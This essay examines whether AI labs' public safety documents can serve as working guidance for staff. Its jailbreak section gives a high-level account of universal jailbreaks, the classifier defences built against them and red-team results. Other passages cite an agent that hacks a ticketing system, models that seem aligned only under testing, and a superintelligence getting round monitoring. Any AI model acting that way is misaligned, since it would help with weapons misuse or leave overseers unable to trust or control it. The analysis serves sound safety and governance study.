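# Public AI safety documents as guidance for staff: can one text serve recruits, regulators, the press and researchers?

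## What these documents are and who reads them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about the dangers of those models. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) have each published several. Some are essays about where AI is heading, some are policies that set precautions according to a model's abilities, and others are research plans or progress reports. All of them are *public safety documents*, in which an AI lab tells outsiders how it sees the risks of its systems and what it does about them.

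Employees read them too. Suppose a manager sends a new safety researcher the company's public statement on AI risk because it is the clearest written account of what the team believes. The researcher has a dozen possible projects and time for one or two. Whether she can plan her work from the statement depends largely on what kind of document it is.

### Four kinds of document

A statement of views explains what a company believes about AI and why it acts as it does. The best-known example is *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic wrote to explain its strategy and contribute to public discussion. *Core views* argues that more computing power has predictably made AI systems more capable, so systems that transform society might arrive within a decade, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. It concludes that a company that cares about safety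 should study the problem by experiment, and on the largest models, because some dangers may not appear in smaller ones.

Anthropic sketched three scenarios for how hard the safety problem might be and took no firm position on which is right. In the optimistic one, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, and the company's job is to gather the evidence and warn others. Anthropic described its research as a portfolio that it hoped would matter most in the intermediate scenario and still be of some use in the other two.

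A new researcher would get a good sense of the field from this document, but not of which work to do first. Anthropic listed six research directions. It called interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can understand, a big and risky bet. It thought that using AI to extend human supervision might be the most promising approach for systems beyond human ability, and that training models on sound procedure instead of results might be the most promising path up to human level and somewhat past it. She couldn't tell from these judgements which project to drop when time runs short. Anthropic acknowledged this, quoting the maxim "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". Assessors at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also looked for a plan. In *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), they summarised the three scenarios and the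 research directions and credited Anthropic with regular updates, but found no explicit strategy for ensuring control or alignment.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, is a similar document, but is organised around principles. OpenAI presented it as a snapshot of its thinking. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, to arrive in one sudden jump. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that releasing each one and learning from its use makes the next one safer. It sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI (systems whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions or intent) and societal disruption. Its five principles are embracing uncertainty, defence in depth (layering safeguards so that all of them must fail before harm occurs),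 methods that scale, human control, and community effort. At the end OpenAI asks for feedback, especially from people who disagree with it, which suggests it had critics and policymakers in mind at least as much as its own staff.

A technical approach goes further into method. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, spend more than a hundred pages on how Google DeepMind means to prevent harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. They describe the result as "a roadmap rather than a solution". They distinguish four areas of risk:

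- misuse, where a user instructs the system to cause harm;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it;
- structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

They then set two of the four aside, arguing that ordinary safety engineering should handle most mistakes and that structural risks often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot supply alone.

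They also state their assumptions and draw a practical consequence from each. They assume powerful AI could plausibly exist by 2030, so they favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to the present training process. They also assume capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them, so the team can test its methods on current models and defer the problems of far stronger ones. This is much closer to something the new researcher can use, because it tells her what the team has left out and why, and if she doubts an assumption, she can see which conclusions depend on it. Yet Shah and colleagues also wrote for outsiders, hoping the paper would help build consensus on standards across the industry.

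*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) announces the paper to a wider public in plainer words. It illustrates misalignment with an AI system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to take occupied seats. It also defines misalignment more loosely, as the pursuit of a goal that differs from human intentions, and drops the condition that the system *knowingly* causes harm. This hardly matters to a newspaper reader, but a researcher deciding whether a particular failure belongs to her project or a colleague's would need the stricter wording.

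The third kind, the frontier safety framework, is a lab's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing models, oversight arrangements and a procedure for updating the policy.

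OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is written for both staff and outsiders. It is meant to track capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also promises to explain how it will "confirm internally and show externally" that its safeguards are sufficient.

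Two terms are central to such a framework. A *threat model* is an account of who or what would cause harm, by which steps and with which capabilities. For example, a few people with basic scientific training want to make a known biological weapon but lack the expertise, an AI model gives them the help they need, and they carry out an attack. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for this threat if it gives such novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It then needs strong safeguards before release. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. Evaluation teams use the threat model to decide what to test for and the threshold to decide which results should change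 the company's plans.

Progress documents, the last kind, report what a lab has done or will do next. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It grades the goals in public but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic says it publishes the roadmap because public goals help it coordinate work across departments and show other developers, policymakers and customers where safety practice is heading. The public version is redacted, but all full-time employees receive the full one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is part of a recurring assessment of the risk its models pose. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings breaks the case for safety into eight numbered claims, so that a reader can dispute one without rejecting the rest. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Shah and Farquhar (2026) at Google DeepMind,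 reviews two years of their team's research and explains why the team changed direction on several topics.

### What each reader wants

Recruits want a reason to join. Anthropic's 2023 statement begins with why its founders started the company, and later argues that some safety research is only possible inside an organisation that trains large models itself. That argument gives graduates a reason to choose a lab over a university. Shah and Farquhar recruit more directly, ending by pointing readers to their open positions.

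Regulators need commitments they can check, and "embracing uncertainty" isn't one. A former Roadmap goal, preserved in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was more specific. It called for the company to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that does at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Outsiders can check the deadline and the test that Anthropic set, even if the underlying data stay inside the company. California and the European Union now also legally require some publication, and OpenAI keeps a separate governance framework for that purpose.

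Journalists look for a clear line. Reporting on changes to OpenAI's framework, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described it as the document OpenAI uses to decide "whether a model is too dangerous to ship". OpenAI's own account involves three categories of capability, two threshold levels and an internal advisory group whose recommendations executives may reject. Constantin's description is fair but not detailed enough to run an evaluation from.

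Staff want an order of priorities. That is the hardest thing to put in a public text, because it reveals which projects a lab has decided not to fund and which risks it has decided to leave to others.

### How to recognise working guidance

*Working guidance* is a text that changes what staff work on, settles disputes between them, or figures in their decisions. A company can publish an honest and accurate account of its beliefs that does none of these things. Five tests help distinguish working guidance from such an account.

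1. **It ranks tasks.** When two projects need the same people, the text favours one. In May 2026 Anthropic recorded on its Roadmap that it had postponed the first phase of an experimental security project from May to September in order to concentrate on broader improvements to its defences.
2. **It rules things out.** Shah and colleagues do this when they exclude structural risks, and again when they leave novel dangers from superintelligence to future work.
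3. **It settles disagreements.** Somebody should be able to lose an argument because of the text. OpenAI's belief in gradual progress could decide a dispute over whether early release helps or harms safety. "Defence in depth" will rarely decide anything, since hardly anyone argues for a single layer of protection.
4. **Staff cite it in decisions.** In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the Astra model as the company's first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and on that ground required stronger safeguards.
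5. **Its authors revise it when their beliefs change.** Frequent revision alone proves little, because a lab can also rewrite a goal that it is about to miss. Anthropic acknowledges the danger and undertakes to try not to weaken Roadmap goals merely because it cannot carry them out.

Anyone can apply the first three by reading closely. The fourth and fifth require evidence about how people inside the company behave, which is much scarcer. A document may also pass for one team and fail for another. For example, a capability threshold gives precise guidance to people who test models for weapons knowledge but almost none to someone choosing between two interpretability projects.

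### Why growth matters

Ten people can share context by talking. They sit in the same meetings and remember why the group abandoned an idea last spring, and a newcomer can ask them. Doubling the team to twenty raises the number of pairs of colleagues from 45 to 190. If that growth took a year, at least half the members missed the founding arguments. Unless somebody writes the reasoning down, each newcomer will reconstruct a slightly different version of it.

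The work has also spread beyond single teams. According to Shah and Farquhar, one team did much of the relevant work when Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, but by July 2026 a huge number of teams across Google were involved. OpenAI gave a similar reason for updating its own framework in 2025, saying that building safeguards takes more planning and coordination across the company than measuring capabilities does. None of this shows that the written text has to be public, since an internal memo could give the same reasoning and also name the projects that lost out.

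### Which documents stand in late 2026

*Core Views* is now a historical document. It predates Anthropic's first scaling policy, from a time when the company had only announced plans to make commitments about capability thresholds. The policy now in force is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and is the ninth version since September 2023. The Roadmap goals date from 19 October 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is a more recent statement of views, though Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote it in his own name.

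OpenAI's position is less settled. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework because, as Constantin reported, the framework no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later the company still used it to classify Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that OpenAI thinks should precede further frontier training by reinforcement learning. It also mentions a framework in preparation to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. Google DeepMind's overall vision has changed least. Shah and Farquhar still refer readers to the 2025 technical approach for it.

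People disagree about whether such a text can also direct daily work. Some think managers find it harder to drop a goal once it has been published. Others think that writing for outsiders leads labs to soften or omit whatever might alarm a regulator or put off a recruit. A third group would have labs replace the single text, either by writing separate documents for different readers or by letting outside inspectors see the work.

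## The case that publishing disciplines a lab

Large organisations often let important work slip without anyone deciding against it. Almost everyone at an AI lab may agree that a safeguard matters, but each of them also has a launch date, a customer or an experiment to look after. Advocates of publishing think a public safety policy can act as a *forcing function*, a public goal or rule that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone.

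Holden Karnofsky, who has made this case, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its RSP, and led the writing of the third version. He originally reasoned that if a company has declared a model with certain abilities unsafe without certain protections, it will try very hard to have those protections ready in time. He thought the declaration didn't have to be unbreakable, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version, it said it had also wanted the RSP to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and to make their importance clear across a large and growing company.

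### From a public goal to pressure on a colleague

The company begins by declaring a goal in public. In the early versions of the RSP, the goals were sets of safeguards, each tied to a capability threshold. The most relevant set here, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protects against both the misuse of a model and the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anthropic defined ASL-3 in some detail before any of its models needed it.

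The goal then becomes common knowledge inside the company. An engineer knows that the leadership backs it and that her colleagues in other departments know this too, so she can ask for their help without first persuading them that the work matters. Karnofsky thinks most of the RSP's force came from this.

Staff now resist anything that endangers the goal. A manager who wants to launch a feature without the required filter has to justify it, and anyone who objects can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is charged with carrying out the policy. Anthropic also has a formal channel for staff to report possible breaches. In February 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations, according to the RSP's public change log (Anthropic, 2026).

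Finally, missing a public goal embarrasses the company and annoys its leaders, and Karnofsky expects performance reviews to reflect it. The older versions of the RSP had a much harsher penalty on paper, since Anthropic might have had to stop training new models until its safeguards caught up. Karnofsky doubts that this threat was the main motivator, because as far as he could see it never made people sacrifice every other objective to the safeguards. If he is right, a lab can drop the threat and keep most of the benefit. Anthropic bet on that in 2026, when it moved to the non-binding goals of its Roadmap.

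### Jailbreaks under ASL-3

The main example is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests so that an AI model answers questions it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so someone trying to build a weapon could keep getting advice from the model for weeks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use when the company made its ASL-3 commitment. Anthropic committed to becoming "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" what its models know about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

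The main new defence was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read what the user types and what the main model writes, and block dangerous answers. A small research team can invent these classifiers, but keeping them running in a commercial product takes many more people. Engineers have to build them into the production systems and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff deal with customers whose legitimate questions are blocked, and somebody has to decide which customers deserve an exemption. Companies that offer Claude on their own platforms have to run the same classifiers. These people report to different managers, have other priorities and don't all agree about what is dangerous.

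Some of their aims also conflict. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless requests it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on some test questions in advanced biology. The same change will bring complaints to the staff who look after life-science customers.

One careless department can undo the work of the rest, because an attacker who finds an unguarded copy of the model on a partner's platform doesn't need to beat the classifiers anywhere else. If only some departments treat the work as urgent, the overall protection will be weak. Karnofsky believes this is roughly what would have happened without something very much like the RSP.

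The written policy gave every department the same goal and broke it down into seven criteria, including attacks by testers, quick fixes for any vulnerability, and equivalent protection on partners' platforms. It also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to take part in decisions across the company and meet regularly with the departments concerned. Karnofsky, who advised that officer, helped teams work out what the commitments required of them. He also says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the RSP.

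The dates fit his account. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 with four layers of defence: control over who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring later, and a procedure for patching new jailbreaks. All four were part of the system it activated seven months later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the company hadn't established that the new model needed these protections. It had decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prepare them early, partly so that it could start improving them.

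The classifiers gave real but incomplete protection. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, taking an average of about 50 hours each. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers in its product might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than the ones in this test and were meant to block fewer harmless requests.

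None of this proves that the published policy was responsible. Karnofsky, whose judgement this is, helped invent such policies, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have acted without one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are poor comparisons because they adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP. Still, Karnofsky's account is more useful than a general claim of success because he describes which people had to cooperate and how the policy helped them do it.

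He is also unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He does not put novices making chemical or biological weapons with a model's help in the very worst category of harm, and he wonders whether strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many. He is more confident that a written policy can get a company to do difficult work it would otherwise have done unevenly.

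### Writing as a discipline

Writing a public document can teach its authors something new. Anthropic wrote its May 2025 safeguards report to explain to its board and the public why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. The authors had to gather information from all over the company, and Karnofsky, who worked on the report, felt that putting it in one place gave them a much better idea of where the defences were still weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

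The published version, though redacted, shows how this works. To argue that its safeguards were sufficient, Anthropic had to state which threats they were sufficient against. It assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months and would be pursuing the kinds of weapon it had designed the classifiers around. Writing down those assumptions made the gaps easier to see, and Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against someone who needs only a little help or takes a different route to a weapon.

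The company also had to define "robust", which it took to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It conceded that others might read its policy as requiring more. It forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Events can prove a forecast like that wrong. Anthropic committed to reassessing the argument at least once a year, and listed developments that would count against it, such as evidence of a black market in jailbreaks. If the company learns of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer has 30 days to investigate and take corrective action.

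After the report was published, Karnofsky saw many decisions about whether to exempt a customer from the classifiers or change how they work, and people often pointed out that the company would have to explain any change in the next update. He likes this pressure because it discourages changes that add risk but doesn't forbid any particular one. It also means that staff were using the report as working guidance, at least those who run these safeguards. However, the evidence is one participant's recollection, and he gives no example of an exemption the company refused for this reason.

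Anthropic has since extended the practice. It describes the 2025 report as an early version of its Risk Reports. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any future model clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold at which the RSP would have required such a case.

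### Aspirational talk

Before any AI lab wrote a scaling policy, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) made a similar argument in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* about corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning what companies say and do about their effects on society and the environment. They argued that a gap between a company's words and its conduct, which most writers on CSR treat as a serious fault, can stimulate improvement even if the company never fully lives up to what it said. They used the term *aspirational talk* for an organisation's descriptions of itself that its current practice can't yet match. Anthropic's early account of ASL-3 fits the definition well, because it described defences that the company still had to build.

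To explain how talk could change conduct, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) start in *Talk-action Dynamics* from the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that some statements are themselves acts. A priest marries a couple by pronouncing them married. A company that announces it will be carbon-neutral by 2030 has likewise committed itself, though it hasn't yet cut any emissions. What follows depends on other people. Campaigners, journalists and regulators compare the announcement with the company's conduct, as do employees who want their workplace to deserve its reputation. All of them can use a visible gap to argue for change.

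Research on the Equator Principles, a voluntary responsibility standard for financial institutions, found that organisations could gradually talk themselves into obligations, a process described as "creeping commitment". BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired parodies and added to the pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels. Lisa Koep interviewed corporate social responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and found that public statements prompted action inside their organisations as well as accountability outside. Emerald Publishing's summary of her research quotes an executive who called such statements a "commitment device".

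A related idea is *auto-communication*, in which an organisation addresses itself through outside audiences. Employees may ignore a promise in an internal email but take it more seriously when a customer or journalist repeats it to them. Mikkelsen (2019), in *Autokommunikation. Hvad er det?*, says that auto-communication serves to raise the sender's self-esteem and confirm its identity. A lab could therefore publish a safety statement that improves its self-image without changing its conduct.

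Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is following its words or choosing words to fit what it already does. Christensen and colleagues point out that companies may like to keep this unclear. When Anthropic published its ASL-3 plan in October 2024, its teams were already building the safeguards, so the match between plan and result is weak evidence that publishing the plan led to the work. Anthropic's 2023 commitment is more likely to have prompted it.

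### When it is supposed to work

Christensen and colleagues expect talk to lead to action mainly when people with recognised authority make the statement in public and critical audiences follow it up. Vague wording can help at the start, because people with different interests can all support it, but it hinders the work once it begins. The ASL-3 security standard included one usefully exact figure, an expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2% in May 2025, counting "security-adjacent roles". A head of security can cite a published figure in a budget meeting, though a company may also stop adding security staff as soon as it reaches the lower end of the range.

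Karnofsky adds that a goal should be ambitious but achievable, and that it should still look worthwhile if circumstances change. He compares this to running, where he is faster over five kilometres when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record. When Anthropic turned to the next safety level, which people generally took to require protection against state-backed attackers, the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared because nobody could see a realistic way to reach it in time. This qualifies the theory of aspirational talk, because it suggests that a gap between words and practice may motivate people only while they believe they can close it.

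Achievable goals can also be too easy. By 2 April 2026, five weeks after publishing its first Roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it succeed, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

Staff also have to be free to argue with the text. In *License to Critique* (2017), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that managers and employees should keep questioning the standards they work under. Winkler, Etter and Castelló (2020), in *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk*, warn that employees disengage if managers keep repeating ideals that contradict what the company does. Outsiders can lose interest too. After enough grand promises, people stop expecting the next one to matter, which Christensen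 and colleagues call "aspirational inflation." Karnofsky doesn't think any wording can make an indifferent company safe; the policy needs some people inside who take it seriously.

### Why not an internal memo?

Much of what Karnofsky describes might still happen if a chief executive sent the same goals to all staff and appointed an officer to enforce them, but published nothing.

Defenders of publication reply that managers can withdraw a memo as quietly as they sent it. Christensen and colleagues, quoting earlier scholars, write that publicity helps to "guarantee that the expression of intention is authentic and binding". Publishing brings in readers whose careers don't depend on the company, and it gives an employee who objects to a change a public text to cite, which is stronger than her own opinion. It also lets outsiders compare one lab's work with another's. Karnofsky hopes that good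 Risk Reports and Roadmaps from Anthropic will push other companies to match them, which a private memo couldn't do.

Anthropic's record shows that publishing a safety policy can make a lab's lapses visible but leaves the lab free to change its rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after the deadline in its policy. Few companies would announce such a small lapse in a purely internal rule. In the same update, however, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

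The reply therefore makes a stronger case that publishing makes a goal hard to drop than that it gets departments to cooperate. In the jailbreak case, the officer, the meetings and the leaders' support were all internal, and so was the full version of the safeguards report, including the details of its threat models. When staff reminded each other that they would have to explain a change, they could have been thinking of the board as much as the public. Staff could probably have used a private text with the same backing for much of their daily coordination, but managers would have found that text easier to abandon.

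## The case that outside readers bend the text

Outside readers make it hard for a lab to drop a published goal, but they also give it reasons to word its statements carefully. A blunt sentence about human extinction may alarm officials or put off customers, and the people who draft company statements know that. Critics think labs respond by understating dangers, presenting separate research bets as one plan, and telling their own history in a way that favours their present policy. If the critics are right, staff who take direction from the published text will be misled by these distortions.

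Critics have made all three charges against OpenAI's 2025 statement of views, though some also admired it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised its crisp and detailed reasoning and asked other labs to publish something similar. He then disputed three assumptions behind it. OpenAI had stated outright that progress will come without sudden jumps, but he had to infer the other two, that AI will remain a tool under human direction and that ordinary economic life will survive the change. OpenAI was still candid enough for a sceptical reader to find the main disagreements.

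### Softening the danger

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* gives the opinions of one author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. The author objects to both OpenAI's strategy and how the company communicates it, and finds the two hard to separate.

OpenAI wrote that the worst failures could bring "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", although it had named extinction in some earlier writings. One complaint, which Mowshowitz shares, is that it should have used the blunter word here too. The phrase could cover extinction, but also a permanent dictatorship in which billions of people go on living. A researcher building a threat model would need to know which of these she is supposed to prevent.

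The MIRI author also thinks OpenAI left out caveats that it had once stated itself. To illustrate safety methods that improve as models improve, OpenAI cited its June 2022 finding that criticisms written by an AI model help people notice flaws in text. A year after that research, OpenAI announced that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that its techniques at the time would therefore not scale to superintelligence. In the 2025 statement, OpenAI concedes part of this by calling the use of greater intelligence to align superintelligence "not yet proven", but it gives no equally direct warning. OpenAI also recommended monitoring, containment and fail-safes for autonomous systems without adding that a superintelligence might get around them, a doubt its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised on his own blog in 2015.

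The MIRI author compares OpenAI's stress on uncertainty to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the statistics on lung cancer and a 1997 Mobil advertisement about global warming. This seems too harsh, because those advertisers used uncertainty to cast doubt on the harm itself, whereas OpenAI listed AI that undermines human control among the failures it foresees and warned against assuming that present training methods will produce aligned systems. The comparison is stronger on what a company does when it is unsure. OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to release systems and learn from them, while the MIRI author thinks it is a reason to wait if an experiment has a decent chance of killing everyone.

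Mild wording matters more if it affects how a company divides up its work. OpenAI's example of a misaligned system is one that acts on behalf of its user and causes unintended harm. Mowshowitz notes that a misaligned system might also act against its user, or might not really have a user. OpenAI's examples of societal disruption include inequality, social tension and authoritarian governments pulling ahead. Mowshowitz worries more that people will hand one decision after another to AI because each handover helps locally, until humans have lost control of events. This could happen without anyone misusing AI or any single system being misaligned. He fears that people inside and outside OpenAI will take the categories too literally "even if the document's authors know better". If managers assign a team to each category, a danger that doesn't fit neatly into any of them may end up with no team.

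It is much harder to show that outside readers caused any of this. OpenAI's leaders may have become less worried, or may have thought the omitted caveats too obvious to repeat. The MIRI author offers a guess about motives, suspecting that the company has pushed itself into a "difficult PR corner" because it keeps making decisions it would once have condemned.

### Separate bets, one plan

A company can describe each of its ideas accurately and still exaggerate how well they fit together. Under its principle of defence in depth, for example, OpenAI trains models to behave safely, tests them and monitors them after release. Mowshowitz likes the layers but doubts that they will fail separately. He thinks a model that can get past one will probably get past the others too, so he would count four extra layers as one second chance at most.

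The odds of total failure depend heavily on whether the safety layers fail independently. Suppose safety training fails one time in ten, and each of four later checks misses the failure one time in ten. If the checks are independent, everything fails once in 100,000 cases. If all four miss the same failures, they protect no better than one check, and everything fails once in 100. OpenAI wrote that stacking layers reduces the odds of failure but did not say by how much, so its principle is compatible with either figure.

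The MIRI author finds a similar problem in OpenAI's account of the pace of progress. OpenAI now regards the development of AGI as "continuous", and bases its preference for early release on that belief. Among AI forecasters, continuous progress usually means progress that follows the existing trend, which can be fast. OpenAI also expects a transformation, starting within a few years, that will make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. The MIRI author reads this as centuries of change in a few years and calls the combination doublespeak. That slightly overstates OpenAI's position, since the company said when the change would start but not when it would be complete. The objection still mostly holds, because engineers may predict progress correctly and still have no time to fix what goes wrong, so predictability alone doesn't justify learning by release.

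Anthropic's *Core Views* raises the same question about a research programme. Anthropic called its six research directions a portfolio, but they are less independent than that word suggests. If its methods for supervising and training models work well, Anthropic expects to get models that appear aligned even under very hard tests. This could mean that safety is easy, or that the models have learned to appear aligned when tested and the situation is close to hopeless. Anthropic thought that telling these cases apart would be nearly impossible without interpretability and "merely very difficult" with it. It would therefore need interpretability, its riskiest bet, to succeed in order to know what success in the other directions meant.

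Andy Matuschak's critical notes, *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), quote Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the plan was really to build powerful models, gain a seat at the table and then be more careful than everyone else, rather than to do the research. He didn't consider such a plan doomed, but he saw that it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders.

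Anthropic said plainly that it had little attachment to its plans and regarded them as short-term bets, which is a good answer to the charge that it oversold its coherence. It also explained the problem with hard tests. A reader who takes *Core Views* for a unified strategy is partly reading that unity into it. This becomes a problem when someone shortens the text for a recruiting talk or an introduction for new staff, keeping the word "portfolio" but dropping the paragraph about tests.

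### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company withheld the full model because it feared misuse, released a partial version, and released the full model months later. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed this caution to its old belief that AGI would arrive in one jump. On that view, a company can prepare only by practising on weak systems as though they were dangerous, and OpenAI said it had done this with GPT-2.

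Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2 and remembered them differently. As Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he praised most of the statement but said none of the caution had rested on a belief in a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, the same gradual approach that the company now presented as new.

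An earlier OpenAI document, a March 2024 comment to a US government agency, supports him on the sequence of events (OpenAI, 2024). In it, OpenAI described a "staged release" of GPT-2 and quoted its explanation from the time, which was that the stages gave people a chance to examine the models, discuss their effects on society and judge the impact of each release before the next. OpenAI released the full model when it saw no significant misuse. When it wrote the comment, the company was arguing about rules for openly released models, so it had reason to stress its caution. But the quoted explanation dates from the release and gives reasons unrelated to a sudden jump. Some people at OpenAI may also have held that belief, and only those who were there could say how much it mattered.

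The dispute matters because staff use past cases as precedents. In both accounts of the delay, GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but the account that staff accept affects who has to produce evidence next time. Suppose a researcher asks for another month of testing before a launch. If the GPT-2 delay was a mistake that followed from a bad theory, her manager can say that the company has outgrown that sort of worry and ask her to prove that the danger is real. If the delay was a sensible test that happened to find nothing, she can say that the company once faced similar uncertainty, spent a few months being cautious and learned what it needed to know.

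Brundage feared that OpenAI was setting up a standard under which staff would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". Mowshowitz argued much the same, saying that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight and that gradual release is useful because the company can still switch the model off if the worries prove right. The MIRI author went further, arguing that a company that says its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to be offering possible justifications in advance for departing from its earlier standards.

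OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, but its statement contains a partial reply. It also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that some future models may carry unacceptable risks. A researcher asking for more testing could cite those lines. The GPT-2 passage also differs between copies. In the copy Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2 and its caution was "disproportionate". On OpenAI's own page, the company "initially didn't release" the model and its caution was "outsized". The second version is more accurate, but in it OpenAI still attributes the delay to a theory it has given up.

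### Incentives and impressions

Matuschak found *Core Views* unpersuasive chiefly because it barely discusses incentives. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all stand to gain if the company moves faster. He thought that if they intended to resist that incentive, they should have explained at length how. Anthropic did warn that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems, and admitted that its work might bias its forecasts of rapid progress. But it didn't say what its investors expected, or what would happen when a safety concern threatened revenue.

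Anthropic's text explains why releasing Claude had become less harmful, but not why the company wanted to release it at all. It says that Anthropic trained the first version in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. When Anthropic posted the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why it wanted to release Claude, and added that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, the company should say so. OpenAI had been franker in 2020, when it said it was selling access to GPT-3 partly to pay for its research, safety and policy work. So an official document can mention money without disaster. Doing so would help staff, because many hard decisions at a lab are about how much revenue to give up for how much safety.

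Matuschak also complained that the two main sources of risk Anthropic named, misaligned systems and social disruption, left out bad people doing bad things. Anthropic mentioned deliberate misuse only briefly, but two years later misuse was one of the main targets of its ASL-3 work. Anthropic may have changed its mind about what was urgent, as it had said it might, rather than softened the text. But an employee who had planned her work from *Core Views* would have prepared for different problems.

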